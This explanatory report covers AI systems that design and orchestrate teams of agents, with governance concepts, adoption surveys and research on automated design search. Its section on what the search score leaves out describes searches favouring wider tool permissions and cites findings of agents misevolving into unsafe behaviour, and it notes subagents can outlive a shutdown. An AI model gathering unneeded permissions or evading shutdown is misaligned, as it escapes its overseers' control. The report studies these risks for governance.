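# AI systems that build and run teams of agents, and the governance of interacting agent populations

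## What does it mean for an AI system to design and deploy a team of agents?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. Several agents can share a task as a team, each with its own role. People can design such a team by hand, and now AI systems can too. One agent takes on a large task, writes instructions for other agents, gives them tools, starts them and combines their results. This raises questions familiar from managing people, such as who may do what, who checks the work and who answers for mistakes. Here, though, the workers are software, and another program may have written their instructions seconds earlier.

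*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of the vocabulary for these questions. Researchers at Gradient Institute wrote it for the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### Agents, teams and populations

Suppose a company asks an AI system to study the home battery market. The system creates a searcher to find sales figures and competitors' prices, an analyst to estimate the market's size and growth, and a checker to compare the draft with its sources.

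Each of them is an agent because it runs in a loop. According to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, an agent checks the results of its own actions and changes course when things go wrong, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for the user. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the program that runs the loop. It turns the model's text into actions, feeds the outcomes back as new input, and can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools, memory and access to services. A single prompt with a single answer does not count as an agent. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans" or "negotiates", they mean that its output resembles what a person planning or negotiating would produce, and they make no claim about understanding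 or intent.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text the model works from). If the battery study covers ten countries, the system may run ten searchers from one specification (a set of instructions and tools). They are separate agents and will soon have different information, but any flaw in the specification affects all ten.

An agent team is several agents that a person or system has set up for a common task. An agent population includes all the agents that can affect one another in a shared environment, whether or not anyone planned them as a team. Agents can affect one another through messages, or through files that one writes and another reads. If a team's analyst agent updates a spreadsheet that another department's scheduling agent relies on, that scheduling agent is part of the population even though nobody put it on the team.

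The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case the company. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the study into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. The agents it launches are its subagents, which take instructions from it even though it is not their principal. A meta-agent is an AI system that designs another agent or a whole team. One system can be both meta-agent and orchestrator, first writing the three specifications and then running the team. The two roles can also be separate. An engineer may launch a meta-agent's design a month after it was produced, and an orchestrator may direct a team that people designed entirely, including the prompts.

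### Designing, configuring and deploying

To say that an AI system "built a team" leaves open which of several acts it performed.

Designing a team means choosing its roles, prompts, models, tools and communication links. The choice of models matters because a checker that runs on the same model as the analyst will tend to miss the analyst's errors. Using different models only partly solves this problem. In a study of more than 350 language models that Reid and colleagues cite, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

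Communication links are also easy to underrate. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request as ordinary text to a booking agent, which fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had had to complete a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the empty fields would have made the booking agent ask for the missing details. Reid and colleagues call such forms structured handoffs and count them among the most effective technical measures available.

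Configuring sets the permissions, budgets and stopping rules that limit how the design runs. The searcher might have permission to read the web and the company's sales records but not to change anything or spend money. Other limits apply to the whole team, such as a maximum number of subagents running at once or a time after which every agent shuts down. Changing the configuration can make a harmless design expensive. For example, if the searcher has a payment card, it may make a purchase while looking for market data.

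Deploying a team of agents means launching them, supervising them and shutting them down. The shutdown signal has to reach the subagents as well as the orchestrator, because subagents can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped.

Different parties can handle the design and deployment of a team of agents. An AI system may write the agents' roles while an engineer sets their permissions and a cloud platform starts the instances. A company that reviews only the prompts has approved a design but may know little about what the team can spend or how long it will run.

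### Who decides the structure of the team

People or a machine can design a team's structure, or it can emerge without any particular designer. These cases range across five levels, from the most human control to the least.

1. A human fixes the structure. Engineers decide in advance which agents exist and in what order they work, and the models only supply the content. Reid and colleagues found this arrangement in some tightly limited systems, where a router agent passes a query to a specialist agent. The specialist receives the whole of the original context, and often only one agent is active at a time, so there is little room for misunderstanding.

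2. An orchestrator chooses subagents during the task. People supply the orchestrator and the means of launching workers, but the number of workers and their instructions depend on what the work turns up. The orchestrator of the battery study might discover that the best Korean figures exist only in Korean and add a searcher for them. Nobody could have reviewed that team before the work began, because it did not yet exist.

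3. A meta-agent searches for a design beforehand. It proposes candidate teams, tries them on sample tasks, and keeps and varies those that score well. The company might supply twenty old market studies with known answers and let the meta-agent find out whether a second checker earns its cost. The result is a design that people can read before they use it, though its merits depend on what the score measured.

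4. A model learns in training to organise teams. Developers already train agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the outcome (does the code pass its tests?) determines what the training strengthens. Developers can apply the same principle to a model whose actions include creating and instructing other agents. The habit of organising then sits in the model itself. There is no blueprint to read, and a reviewer has to infer the habit from the teams that the model sets up on many different tasks.

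5. Agents organise themselves without anyone asking. A mild case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment with email, memory and a group chat. Their task was to interact with agents elsewhere. According to Reid and colleagues, they built a public code repository as a contact point, wrote files by which other agents could find them, and entered themselves in online directories of agents. Someone had asked for contact, but nobody had prescribed these arrangements. In the full form of this step, agents that were supposed to work separately begin to divide the labour, and no launch record lists the resulting team.

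Real systems mix these arrangements. A model that has learned to organise teams will usually act as an orchestrator during the task, within permissions that a person wrote. Moving along the sequence changes when people can examine the team's structure. They can examine it before the work starts if a person designed it or a meta-agent found it in advance. They can see an orchestrator's choices only as it makes them, and if agents organise themselves, people may have to reconstruct the structure afterwards.

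### Four governance practices

Reid and colleagues single out four practices that groups of agents put under particular strain.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and to the principals responsible for them. Suppose the battery study overstates the market tenfold because the searcher copied a figure in the wrong currency, the analyst used it, and the checker compared the draft with the searcher's notes instead of the original page. An investigator would have to combine several records and judge which step was decisive, whereas one record would be enough if a single agent had done all the work. Sometimes no single step is decisive, because the harm came from a combination of individually reasonable actions.

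Authorisation means making sure that every agent acts with a mandate from a principal. For a single agent, this means checking whether an action falls within its permissions. When agents create other agents, each new agent needs its own mandate, which should generally be a subset of its creator's permissions. Somebody also has to manage that mandate until the agent ends.

Oversight is the ability of responsible humans to see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time. A person can perhaps follow one search agent, but ten agents produce ten times the activity, and the reasons for a conclusion are spread across their separate contexts and the messages between them.

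Evaluation establishes whether a system is fit for its purpose, both at launch and for as long as it runs. Good results for each agent do not show that the team is fit for its purpose. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The assembled team therefore needs to be tested over many rounds of interaction. This assumes that the team stays the same between the test and the real work. If an orchestrator picks new subagents for every task, testers can at most sample the teams it tends to produce.

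All four practices need stable identities for agents. A log entry that reads "searcher" is of little use when ten searchers were running.

### Three governance settings

How far a company can carry out these practices depends on whose agents its own agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least amount of common governance that binds any two interacting agents. (Their own name for the single setting is "singular".)

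| Setting | Who makes the rules | Basis of trust | The battery study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | All the agents belong to the company |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules, by mutual agreement or on a platform's terms | The shared framework vouches for its members | The searcher buys data from a supplier's agent on a marketplace |
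| Open | No common authority exists, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Each side verifies the other, or there is no trust | The searcher deals with unknown agents on the web |

An organisation moves from one setting to another by deciding where to deploy its agents, and greater capability alone does not move it. It can also move without noticing. A customer service agent looks like a case of single governance until a customer sends their own agent to deal with it, and the company then controls only one side of the exchange. An "organisation" can also be part of a firm, so two divisions with separate rules and conflicting interests can have a federated relationship.

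### How common such teams were in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about industry practice as of mid-2026. They found that organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to work as teams. The acknowledgements name ten people for these consultations, so the account is informed but narrow.

Coding was the exception, as commercial coding tools did launch worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Software suits agents because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports that in a McKinsey survey of August 2026, software development had the highest share of respondents who saw agents in use at scale, at 31%.

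Reid and colleagues had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, although products for doing so were on sale. They list ServiceNow's orchestrator, which coordinates specialised agents across departments. Risk assessment is part of the reason. An assessor has to approve a system whose possible activities nobody can list in advance, and the usual solution is to narrow the system until a conventional assessment can cover it.

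Other evidence suggests that "rare" is slightly too strong. The consultancy Deloitte found that 15% of organisations had reached scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents, while 43% were expanding their use of agents and 42% were still testing or had a few deployments. These shares add up to 100%, which suggests that they exclude firms with no agents. The survey covered 501 senior leaders in the United States and ran from April to June 2026, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), so it covers much the same months as the Australian consultations. Deloitte's press release notes that many of the 15% used their teams for low-risk work with low returns. At least one named firm has gone further. PYMNTS's *Super Agents Are Connecting What Enterprise Software Kept Separate* (2026) reported in July that the clothing company Levi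 Strauss had built agents for human resources, finance, IT and retail and was connecting them into one interface. A common interface need not mean, however, that the agents hand work to one another.

Surveys from November 2026 do not show a sharp change. TCS (2026), an IT services company, surveyed executives in 25 countries and found that 9% reported having agents that could securely orchestrate workflows across business applications. This is at best a rough proxy for the use of agent teams, since a single agent might do such work. Mills's *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* says that 79% of the 2,005 executives surveyed by Genpact, another services firm, reported agents in production. Only 20% of the companies used agents widely and consistently across several functions, according to StartupCafe's *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea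 curentă*.

All of these surveys rely on executives' accounts of their own firms, and the companies behind them sell services in this market. They support the modest conclusion that by late 2026 agents were common in large firms and connected agents were much less common. None of the figures distinguishes connected teams designed by an AI system from those designed by people.

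## How does an AI system search for a team design before the work begins?

To find a team for the battery study before the work begins, a meta-agent needs a range of teams it can write down, a way to move from one candidate to the next, and a score for ranking them. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) called these the search space, the search algorithm and the evaluation function in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. Their paper gave the research area its name, and later systems mostly change one of these three components.

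### The problem in symbols

Write a design as S = (R, M, T, G, P). R is the set of roles with their prompts, M assigns a language model to each role, and T lists the tools. G is the communication graph, which fixes who may send messages to whom, and P is the protocol, meaning the form and order of the messages. Given n validation tasks x₁ to xₙ and a way of scoring the results, the meta-agent looks for the design with the highest value of

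J(S) = (1/n) · Σᵢ score(S, xᵢ) − λ · cost(S)

cost(S) is the average cost of running the team on one task, and λ is how much score the developer will give up to save a dollar. Suppose a three-agent team scores 0.80 on twenty old market studies at $2 a study, and adding a second checker raises the score to 0.84 and the cost to $6. With λ at 0.01 per dollar, both designs come to 0.78, so the second checker is worth adding only if λ is lower than that.

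There are too many possible team designs to try them all. Five agents have twenty possible one-way links between them, which gives 2²⁰ communication graphs, or about a million. A choice of four models for each agent multiplies that by 1,024, so there are about a billion designs, not counting differences in prompts. Each trial also costs money, because the team has to work through the validation tasks. The methods below therefore try a few dozen designs at most and rely on a language model to propose ones worth trying.

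Most of them also solve a smaller problem than the formula describes. They hold some parts of S fixed, and the early ones set λ to zero. Many of the "agents" they design are also simpler than the battery study's searcher. Each is a single model call with a role in its prompt, and ordinary code chains the calls together. Results on such chains should be applied to teams of full agents with some caution.

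### Writing teams as code

In Meta Agent Search, a method by Hu and colleagues, the meta-agent writes each design as a computer program. A program can express any prompt, branch or loop, so in theory the search space includes every possible design. In practice, a framework of under 100 lines handles the calls to the model, and the meta-agent fills in one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

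1. An archive starts with known hand-made designs and their scores. One is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and another is a debate between several instances.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and turns it into code. It reviews its own proposal twice to check that the idea is new.
3. The program runs on the validation tasks. If it crashes, the meta-agent has up to five attempts at a repair.
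4. The design joins the archive with its score, and the cycle starts again.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the meta-agent and GPT-3.5 for the agents in its designs, both long out of date. They first ran 25 rounds of search on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids, using 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing. The third round produced a design that writes several reasoned answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs built on it. The best design from the search solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-made one, but with so few puzzles the margins of error overlap.

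The results were clearer where the model already had the knowledge it needed. In reading comprehension, the best design scored 79.4 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while the best hand-made design scored 65.8. On mathematics problems in several languages, the figures were 53.4% and 39.0%. A rival method that rewrote only the prompts reached 30.6% on the same problems, so most of the gain in mathematics came from the structure. On graduate science and general knowledge, the gains were three or four points, about the size of the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, in which case a better arrangement of calls could catch slips but not supply the missing facts.

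### Searching a tree of workflows

Meta Agent Search keeps its history as one growing list, while *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) arranges it as a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, meaning a predefined sequence of model calls, and each branch is one change to it. AFlow holds the model, its randomness setting and the output format fixed. It searches over the prompts, the code that links the calls, and seven ready-made building blocks, such as voting among several answers or running tests on generated code. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in game-playing programs and spends most of its trials on promising branches while still sampling others.

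A round has four steps. The first is selection. From the k candidates, which are the best workflows so far plus the blank template the search began with, the algorithm draws one. The probability of drawing candidate i, whose score is sᵢ, is

p(i) = 0.2/k + 0.8 · exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

The first term gives every candidate an equal share and the second favours high scores. If three candidates score 60, 62 and 65 points, their chances of being selected are about 14%, 23% and 62%. Weaker candidates keep a chance because a search that always extended the highest scorer could get stuck on that design.

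In the expansion step, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tests) reads the record of the selected workflow, including which earlier changes helped and which did harm, and makes one further change. In the evaluation step, the system runs the new workflow five times on the validation set, since a single run would be noisy. In the backpropagation step, it adds the result to the selected workflow's record, which the model will read the next time it extends that workflow. The search stops after twenty rounds, or sooner if the best scores no longer improve.

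In one logged run on school mathematics, the search started from a single call with no prompt. In round 5 the optimiser added a reviewer that altered finished answers without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. In round 14 it added a step that rephrased each problem but focused too narrowly on the word "discount", and accuracy fell again. The tree kept the earlier designs, so neither mistake spoiled the rest of the search.

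Across six benchmarks using GPT-4o-mini, AFlow's designs averaged 80.3, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-made method and 72.8 for asking the model directly. On some tasks, the designs also let a small model beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of its running cost. Meta Agent Search averaged only 67.2 here, below asking the model directly, although it had beaten every hand-made baseline in Hu and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to the way Meta Agent Search stores its past designs as a list. That may be right, but they were running a competitor's method themselves. Hu and colleagues had also used GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, may have gained less from the structure.

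A design that works well for one model may work less well for another. When GPT-4o-mini ran two workflows that AFlow had found for a set of Python problems, the one found with GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% and the one found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%. A company that changes its model may therefore have to search again, at a moderate price. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search of twenty rounds cost about $44.

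Later work extends the tree search to teams that use tools. *FlowScout* (2026) executes each candidate workflow and uses the type of failure to guide the next change. If a workflow calls the wrong tool, the optimiser may insert or refine a tool-calling step. If the tool receives invalid input, the optimiser may rewrite the prompt that generates the input.

### Designing from a description

A company with no scored market studies cannot run either search. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) presents a system that needs only a description of the type of task. The system builds the team as a finite state machine, which is a list of situations, called states, with rules for moving between them. The machine starts in one state and finishes in one of one or more final states.

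A designer model first writes the agents, giving each a name, a system prompt and tools. It is told to use as few agents as the task allows. It then writes the states. Each state has an instruction, an agent to carry it out, a verifier and a list of "listeners", the agents that will receive the result. The verifier compares the agent's output with conditions written in plain language. If the output meets one of them, the team moves to the state assigned to that condition, which may be an earlier one. If it meets none, the agent gets feedback and tries again. In the battery study, a checker that found a currency error could return the work to the searcher, whereas a fixed pipeline would have to continue to the next step.

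First drafts had too many states, so a second model compares the states in pairs and merges those whose agents have nearly the same role. Removing the merging step lowered the score on five machine-learning tasks from 0.83 to 0.61, and removing the ability to return to an earlier state lowered the score on software development from 0.85 to 0.35.

With GPT-4o throughout, MetaAgent came close to the 0.86 scored by Data Interpreter, a hand-made system for machine-learning work. On software development it scored more than double the 0.35 of the hand-made MetaGPT, but the comparison covered only five small programs with four checks each, so the difference was 17 passes against 7. Design took only about 5,400 of the 47,800 tokens that the software tasks used. Zhang, Liu and Xiao also tried a weaker model, GPT-3.5, in one position at a time. With GPT-3.5 as the designer, the team scored zero on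 two of the five machine-learning tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the worker, it scored zero on three, even though GPT-4o was still the designer.

MetaAgent checks results while the team works. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026), a different system with a similar name, also checks the team itself before it starts. Its planner divides the task among a few agents in a graph without loops and gives each a contract that states its inputs, outputs and the tests its output must pass. A web search collects background for each role, and another module writes the prompts and tool settings. A static check then confirms that each agent is well formed and can start, and a verifier model checks its behaviour by simulating it on typical inputs. The system sends each failure back to the stage that caused it, so it searches again if knowledge is missing and makes a new plan if a contract is broken.

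During the work, each agent's output must pass its tests before it reaches the next agent. When an output fails, the system classifies the error as one of three types. Xu and Tai give the example of a Python function that should return true if two numbers are closer than a threshold, but whose code uses "at most" instead of "less than". If the analyst pointed out the strict inequality and the programmer ignored it, the error is local and the programmer tries again. If the analyst never mentioned it, the error is upstream and the analyst repeats its work first. If no existing agent could plausibly fix the problem, the error is structural and the system redesigns that part of the team.

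Xu and Tai used AFlow's benchmarks, test questions and worker model, so both sets of results can appear in one table. The scores for the first four methods come from the *AFlow* paper.

| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | Reading (DROP) | Multi-document questions (HotpotQA) | Python (HumanEval) | Python (MBPP) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 68.3 | 68.1 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
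| Vote among five reasoned answers | 78.8 | 68.9 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| Meta Agent Search | 76.6 | 64.5 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 80.6 | 73.5 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |
| Meta-Agent | 82.7 | 69.5 | 96.0 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 69.6 | 82.7 |

Meta-Agent leads on five of the six benchmarks and by 2.4 points on average, but competition mathematics accounts for nearly all of that average lead. On the other five benchmarks together, the two systems are within 0.2 points of each other. Xu and Tai also report single runs, which makes differences of one or two points hard to interpret. The results do show that a meta-agent can match a twenty-round search without any scored tasks to search on. When Xu and Tai removed one part at a time on the reading benchmark, removing verification caused the largest loss (7.1 points), while removing planning lost 3.5. With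 Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every position, the average rose to 87.9, but the comparison doesn't include that model answering alone, so it is unclear how much the team contributed.

All these benchmarks consist of short tasks. *Confucius Code Agent*, by Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026), comes closer to commercial work. The researchers, from Meta and Harvard, gave a meta-agent a general description of an assistant for large codebases. It wrote the prompts, tool connections and settings, then revised them against a production-grade test set until the results stopped improving. The resulting coding agent has helpers, including one that condenses long histories and another that takes notes for later sessions. On SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 real software problems, it solved 52.7% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 43.6% for SWE-Agent, a standard research framework running the same model. With GPT-5.2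 it solved 59.0%, compared with the 56.0% OpenAI had reported using its own framework. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the meta-agent, because people devised the memory and note-taking that the design draws on.

### Training a model to design teams

A developer can also train the AI that designs the team. *FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-agent that designs a new team for every question a user asks. The researchers trained it first on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek R1, and then by reinforcement learning, in which they ran each proposed team and based the reward on its performance, complexity and efficiency. On three sets of programming problems, the resulting teams beat OpenAI's o1-mini by 10.52%. Because o1-mini is a single model, this comparison doesn't show whether a fixed team would have done as well.

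*MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the designer's job among three agents. A generator writes the roles, protocol and tools for each question. An implementor chooses a model for each role from a pool. A rectifier monitors the team as it works, and if a tool fails or spending passes a limit, it may change a prompt, reassign a tool or rewrite the workflow. All three are separately trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

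For each training question, the generator drafts four templates and the implementor completes each in two ways, which gives eight teams before any repairs. A team that succeeds gets a reward equal to the average cost divided by its own cost, and a team that fails gets 0. Suppose one team succeeds for $0.02, another succeeds for $0.06 and a third fails after spending $0.04. The average cost is $0.04, so the rewards are 2, 0.67 and 0. The value of a template is the average reward of the teams built from it. Training then shifts the generator towards the higher-valued of two templates, with a stronger shift when the difference in value is larger. The other two agents learn from their own choices in the same way.

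MAS² had the highest score on all seven benchmarks in the main comparison. On HotpotQA it reached 89.3%, against 86.0% for the best rival. Removing the rectifier lowered its score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points. However, MAS² could pick among five models for every role, while Wang and colleagues ran the rival multi-agent systems on two models and averaged the results.

Their test with newer models was less encouraging. GPT-5-Mini on its own solved 87.3% of the competition problems for $1.22. MAS² solved 88.6% for $2.22 with GPT-5-Mini and one other new model added to its pool, and 90.6% for $16.14 with GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last result was 3.3 points higher than GPT-5-Mini alone but cost thirteen times as much. Better individual models left less room for the design to improve on them, at least on questions with short answers. The coding results of Wong and colleagues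 suggest there is more room on long tasks.

### When a search pays for itself

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) is the most direct test of whether meta-agents learn as they search and whether they are worth their cost. El and colleagues rebuilt the loop of Hu and colleagues with GPT-4o as the meta-agent and GPT-3.5 inside the designs, and ran it for 30 rounds, three times on each of four datasets. They varied only which earlier designs the meta-agent saw before it wrote the next one. In the original version it saw all of them. In the second it saw only the seven hand-made starting designs, so it learned nothing from its own work. In the third it saw the seven best designs so far. The table shows how the design that did best in the search scored on held-out questions.

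| Dataset | Best hand-made design | All earlier designs shown | Own designs ignored | Best seven shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths in several languages (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse on all four datasets when it was shown all its earlier designs than when it ignored them, though mathematics accounts for most of the difference. This is evidence against the idea that each design is a stepping stone to the next. Showing it only the best seven designs gave the highest scores during the search, but no advantage over ignoring history on held-out questions. There were only three runs, and some results varied between them by several points. Still, much of the apparent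 learning in Meta Agent Search may come from sampling thirty designs and keeping the best.

Sending each question to whichever of the thirty designs suits it helps only if they succeed on different questions. El and colleagues found that the designs mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones. Selecting the best seven as parents made the designs more alike. The similarity measure rates strong designs as alike simply because they succeed often, but a second measure showed the same pattern. For about 95% of the training questions, at least one of the ninety designs from the three runs had the right answer. This is weak evidence that the designs have different strengths, because two of the four datasets are multiple-choice, and ninety guessers would together hit nearly every answer on those by luck.

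The last part of the study covers cost. A search has a fixed cost, and each task then has a running cost. The simplest way to calculate the break-even point is to divide the cost of the search by the saving per task. In an invented example, a search that costs $300 and saves $0.02 per task pays for itself after 300 / 0.02 = 15,000 tasks.

In the study, the machine-made designs cost more to run than the hand-made ones, so they could save money only by being right more often. El and colleagues therefore compared the cost of each correct answer. Suppose the hand-made design costs $0.10 a task and is right half the time, so each correct answer costs $0.20. The new design costs $0.11 a task and is right 65% of the time. Getting that many correct answers from the hand-made design would cost 0.65 × $0.20 = $0.13 a task. The saving is again $0.02 a task, and the search breaks even at 15,000 tasks.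 If the new design were right only 55% of the time, it would save nothing, and no number of tasks would recover the $300 spent on the search.

El and colleagues found that the system recovered its design cost only on reading and general knowledge, after about 15,000 questions, and only in the version that ignored its own history.

This is strong evidence against one kind of search, tested with old models and cheap questions, but it doesn't rule out search in other settings. One AFlow search cost $44, which the hypothetical saving of $0.02 would recover after 2,200 tasks. MetaAgent spent only about a ninth of its tokens on design, so design adds little to its total token use. Cost per correct answer also ignores what the answer is worth. In the example, the new design gives 15 more correct answers per hundred tasks for an extra dollar. If each of those answers is worth $1 to the company, it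 recovers the $300 after about 2,150 tasks. Search makes sense for work that is frequent, easy to score and expensive to get wrong, so a market study that a company commissions twice a year is a poor candidate.

### What the score leaves out

A search improves only what J(S) includes. If two designs for the battery study score the same, the search treats them as equal, even if one also lets the searcher edit the company's sales records. If that wider permission raises the score even slightly, the search will select it, and wider permissions often do raise the score. When Zhang and colleagues removed the search engine and code interpreter from MetaAgent's teams, the teams' score on graduate science questions fell from 0.60 to 0.52. A search on score alone would therefore always grant both tools, even though a code interpreter can do far more than answer science questions.

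The search also gives no weight to legibility, meaning how easily a person can understand the design. Hu and colleagues argue that writing designs in code helps, because people can read and audit a program. El and colleagues disagree, and warn that systems produced inside an automated loop are hard to audit or control before deployment. Both can be right, since a readable program may still be needlessly complicated. The best ARC design for GPT-3.5 had an elaborate feedback mechanism, but a simpler design did better when Hu and colleagues switched to stronger models. Labels can also mislead. The meta-agent named one of its best mathematics designs "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", although the framework handled only text.

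The third omission is safe behaviour. Hu and colleagues list safety among the things an evaluation function could measure, but they optimised only performance and handled safety outside the search, by running the generated code in isolated containers and inspecting it by hand. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what can happen when agents improve themselves through experience. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that drifts into unintended and sometimes harmful behaviour, and they found it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and they introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. The study shows that improvement on one measure can come with a loss on another. It does not show how large that loss would be in a search for a team, because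 these agents changed during use, whereas a design search compares candidates beforehand.

Developers can add some of the missing properties to the objective. MAS² includes running cost in its reward, and FlowReasoner's reward also covers complexity, which is at least a rough stand-in for legibility. For permissions, a fixed limit is better than a weight, because a high enough score elsewhere could outweigh the penalty for any permission. The search can discard every design whose tools go beyond an approved list, and a program can check this before the team runs. Somebody still has to decide what each role needs and consider how permissions combine. An agent that reads confidential records and another that posts to the web may each be acceptable alone, but a link between them creates a way for the records to leak.

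Harmful behaviour is harder to include in the search objective because it may be rare. If a team is run five times on each of twenty validation tasks, and it misuses a tool once in 1,000 runs on average, it has about a 90% chance of completing all 100 runs without misusing the tool. Picking the best of thirty candidates on a noisy measure also tends to inflate the winner's score, because the winner is partly lucky. In the study by El and colleagues, the general-knowledge design that won under the best-seven rule scored 76.6 during the search and 65.8 on new questions. The new questions may have been harder, but the winners' scores fell on the other three datasets as well. A safety score in the objective could be inflated in the same way.

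The other form of the reply is to search for performance first and check the winner afterwards. This avoids an inflated result as long as the check uses fresh tasks and nobody feeds the result back into the search. It also allows more thorough testing, since only one design needs it. If the winner fails, though, the runners-up may be little help, because designs from one search tend to behave alike and may well share the fault. The company would then have to pay for another search under tighter limits.

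Xu and Tai's Meta-Agent offers a middle way, since every output must pass tests that can include checks for forbidden patterns. Verification also raised accuracy in their experiments, so checking and performance need not conflict. But the experiments measured accuracy, not whether the verifier would catch a harmful action that leads to a correct answer. In the main comparison, the verifier ran on the same model as the agents it checked, so it may share their errors.

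A team designed in advance may still change during a task, since the MAS² rectifier can reassign tools and rewrite the workflow. Comparing the tool list with the approved one after every repair would take little compute, but repeating hundreds of safety trials each time could easily use more compute than the task itself.

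## How do models assemble and direct teams while they work, and when does it help?

Unlike a design search, an orchestrator assembles its team during the task. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, models this as a series of choices. At step t, the orchestrator observes the state of the whole task, sₜ, and draws an action from its policy, the general rule it uses to choose actions: aₜ ~ Π(· | sₜ). The action might create a searcher with its own role, model and tools. Because each action depends on the state, the same policy can produce three subagents for one question and thirty for the next.

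### The orchestrator's loop

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a loop in the commercial research feature of its Claude models. The loop would run as follows for the battery study.

1. The orchestrator divides the task. It drafts a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could disappear with it. It then decides how many subagents the plan needs.
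2. It writes each subagent's instructions. These give an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The German searcher might have to find the number of home batteries sold in 2025, from official or industry sources, and leave prices to another searcher.
3. It launches three to five subagents at once. Each can also use several tools at the same time. According to Anthropic, these two kinds of parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.
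4. It collects the results. Each subagent searches, judges what it has found, refines its next query and returns a short summary, so the orchestrator never has to read all the pages the searchers read.
5. It checks the findings against the plan. If the Korean figures are missing, it can launch another searcher or change its strategy. If it has enough, it stops, and a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

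Some early versions launched 50 subagents for a simple question, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources, or had agents distracting one another with constant updates. Short instructions also caused problems. When an orchestrator told its subagents simply to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

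Anthropic's main remedy was better prompts. The orchestrator's prompt now includes rough staffing rules, because the models judged poorly how much effort a question needed. The rules assign one agent and three to ten tool calls to a simple factual question, two to four subagents with ten to fifteen calls each to a comparison, and more than ten subagents to complex research. But a model can fail to follow rules in a prompt. A company that must never run more than twenty subagents needs that limit enforced by the harness, the software that launches them.

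The loop also had a bottleneck because the orchestrator waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it continued. One slow subagent held up the rest, and the orchestrator could not redirect a subagent that was searching in the wrong direction. Running the subagents asynchronously would remove the wait, but the orchestrator would then have to combine results that arrived at different times and might be based on different versions of the plan.

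### What Anthropic's team gained and what it cost

A team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

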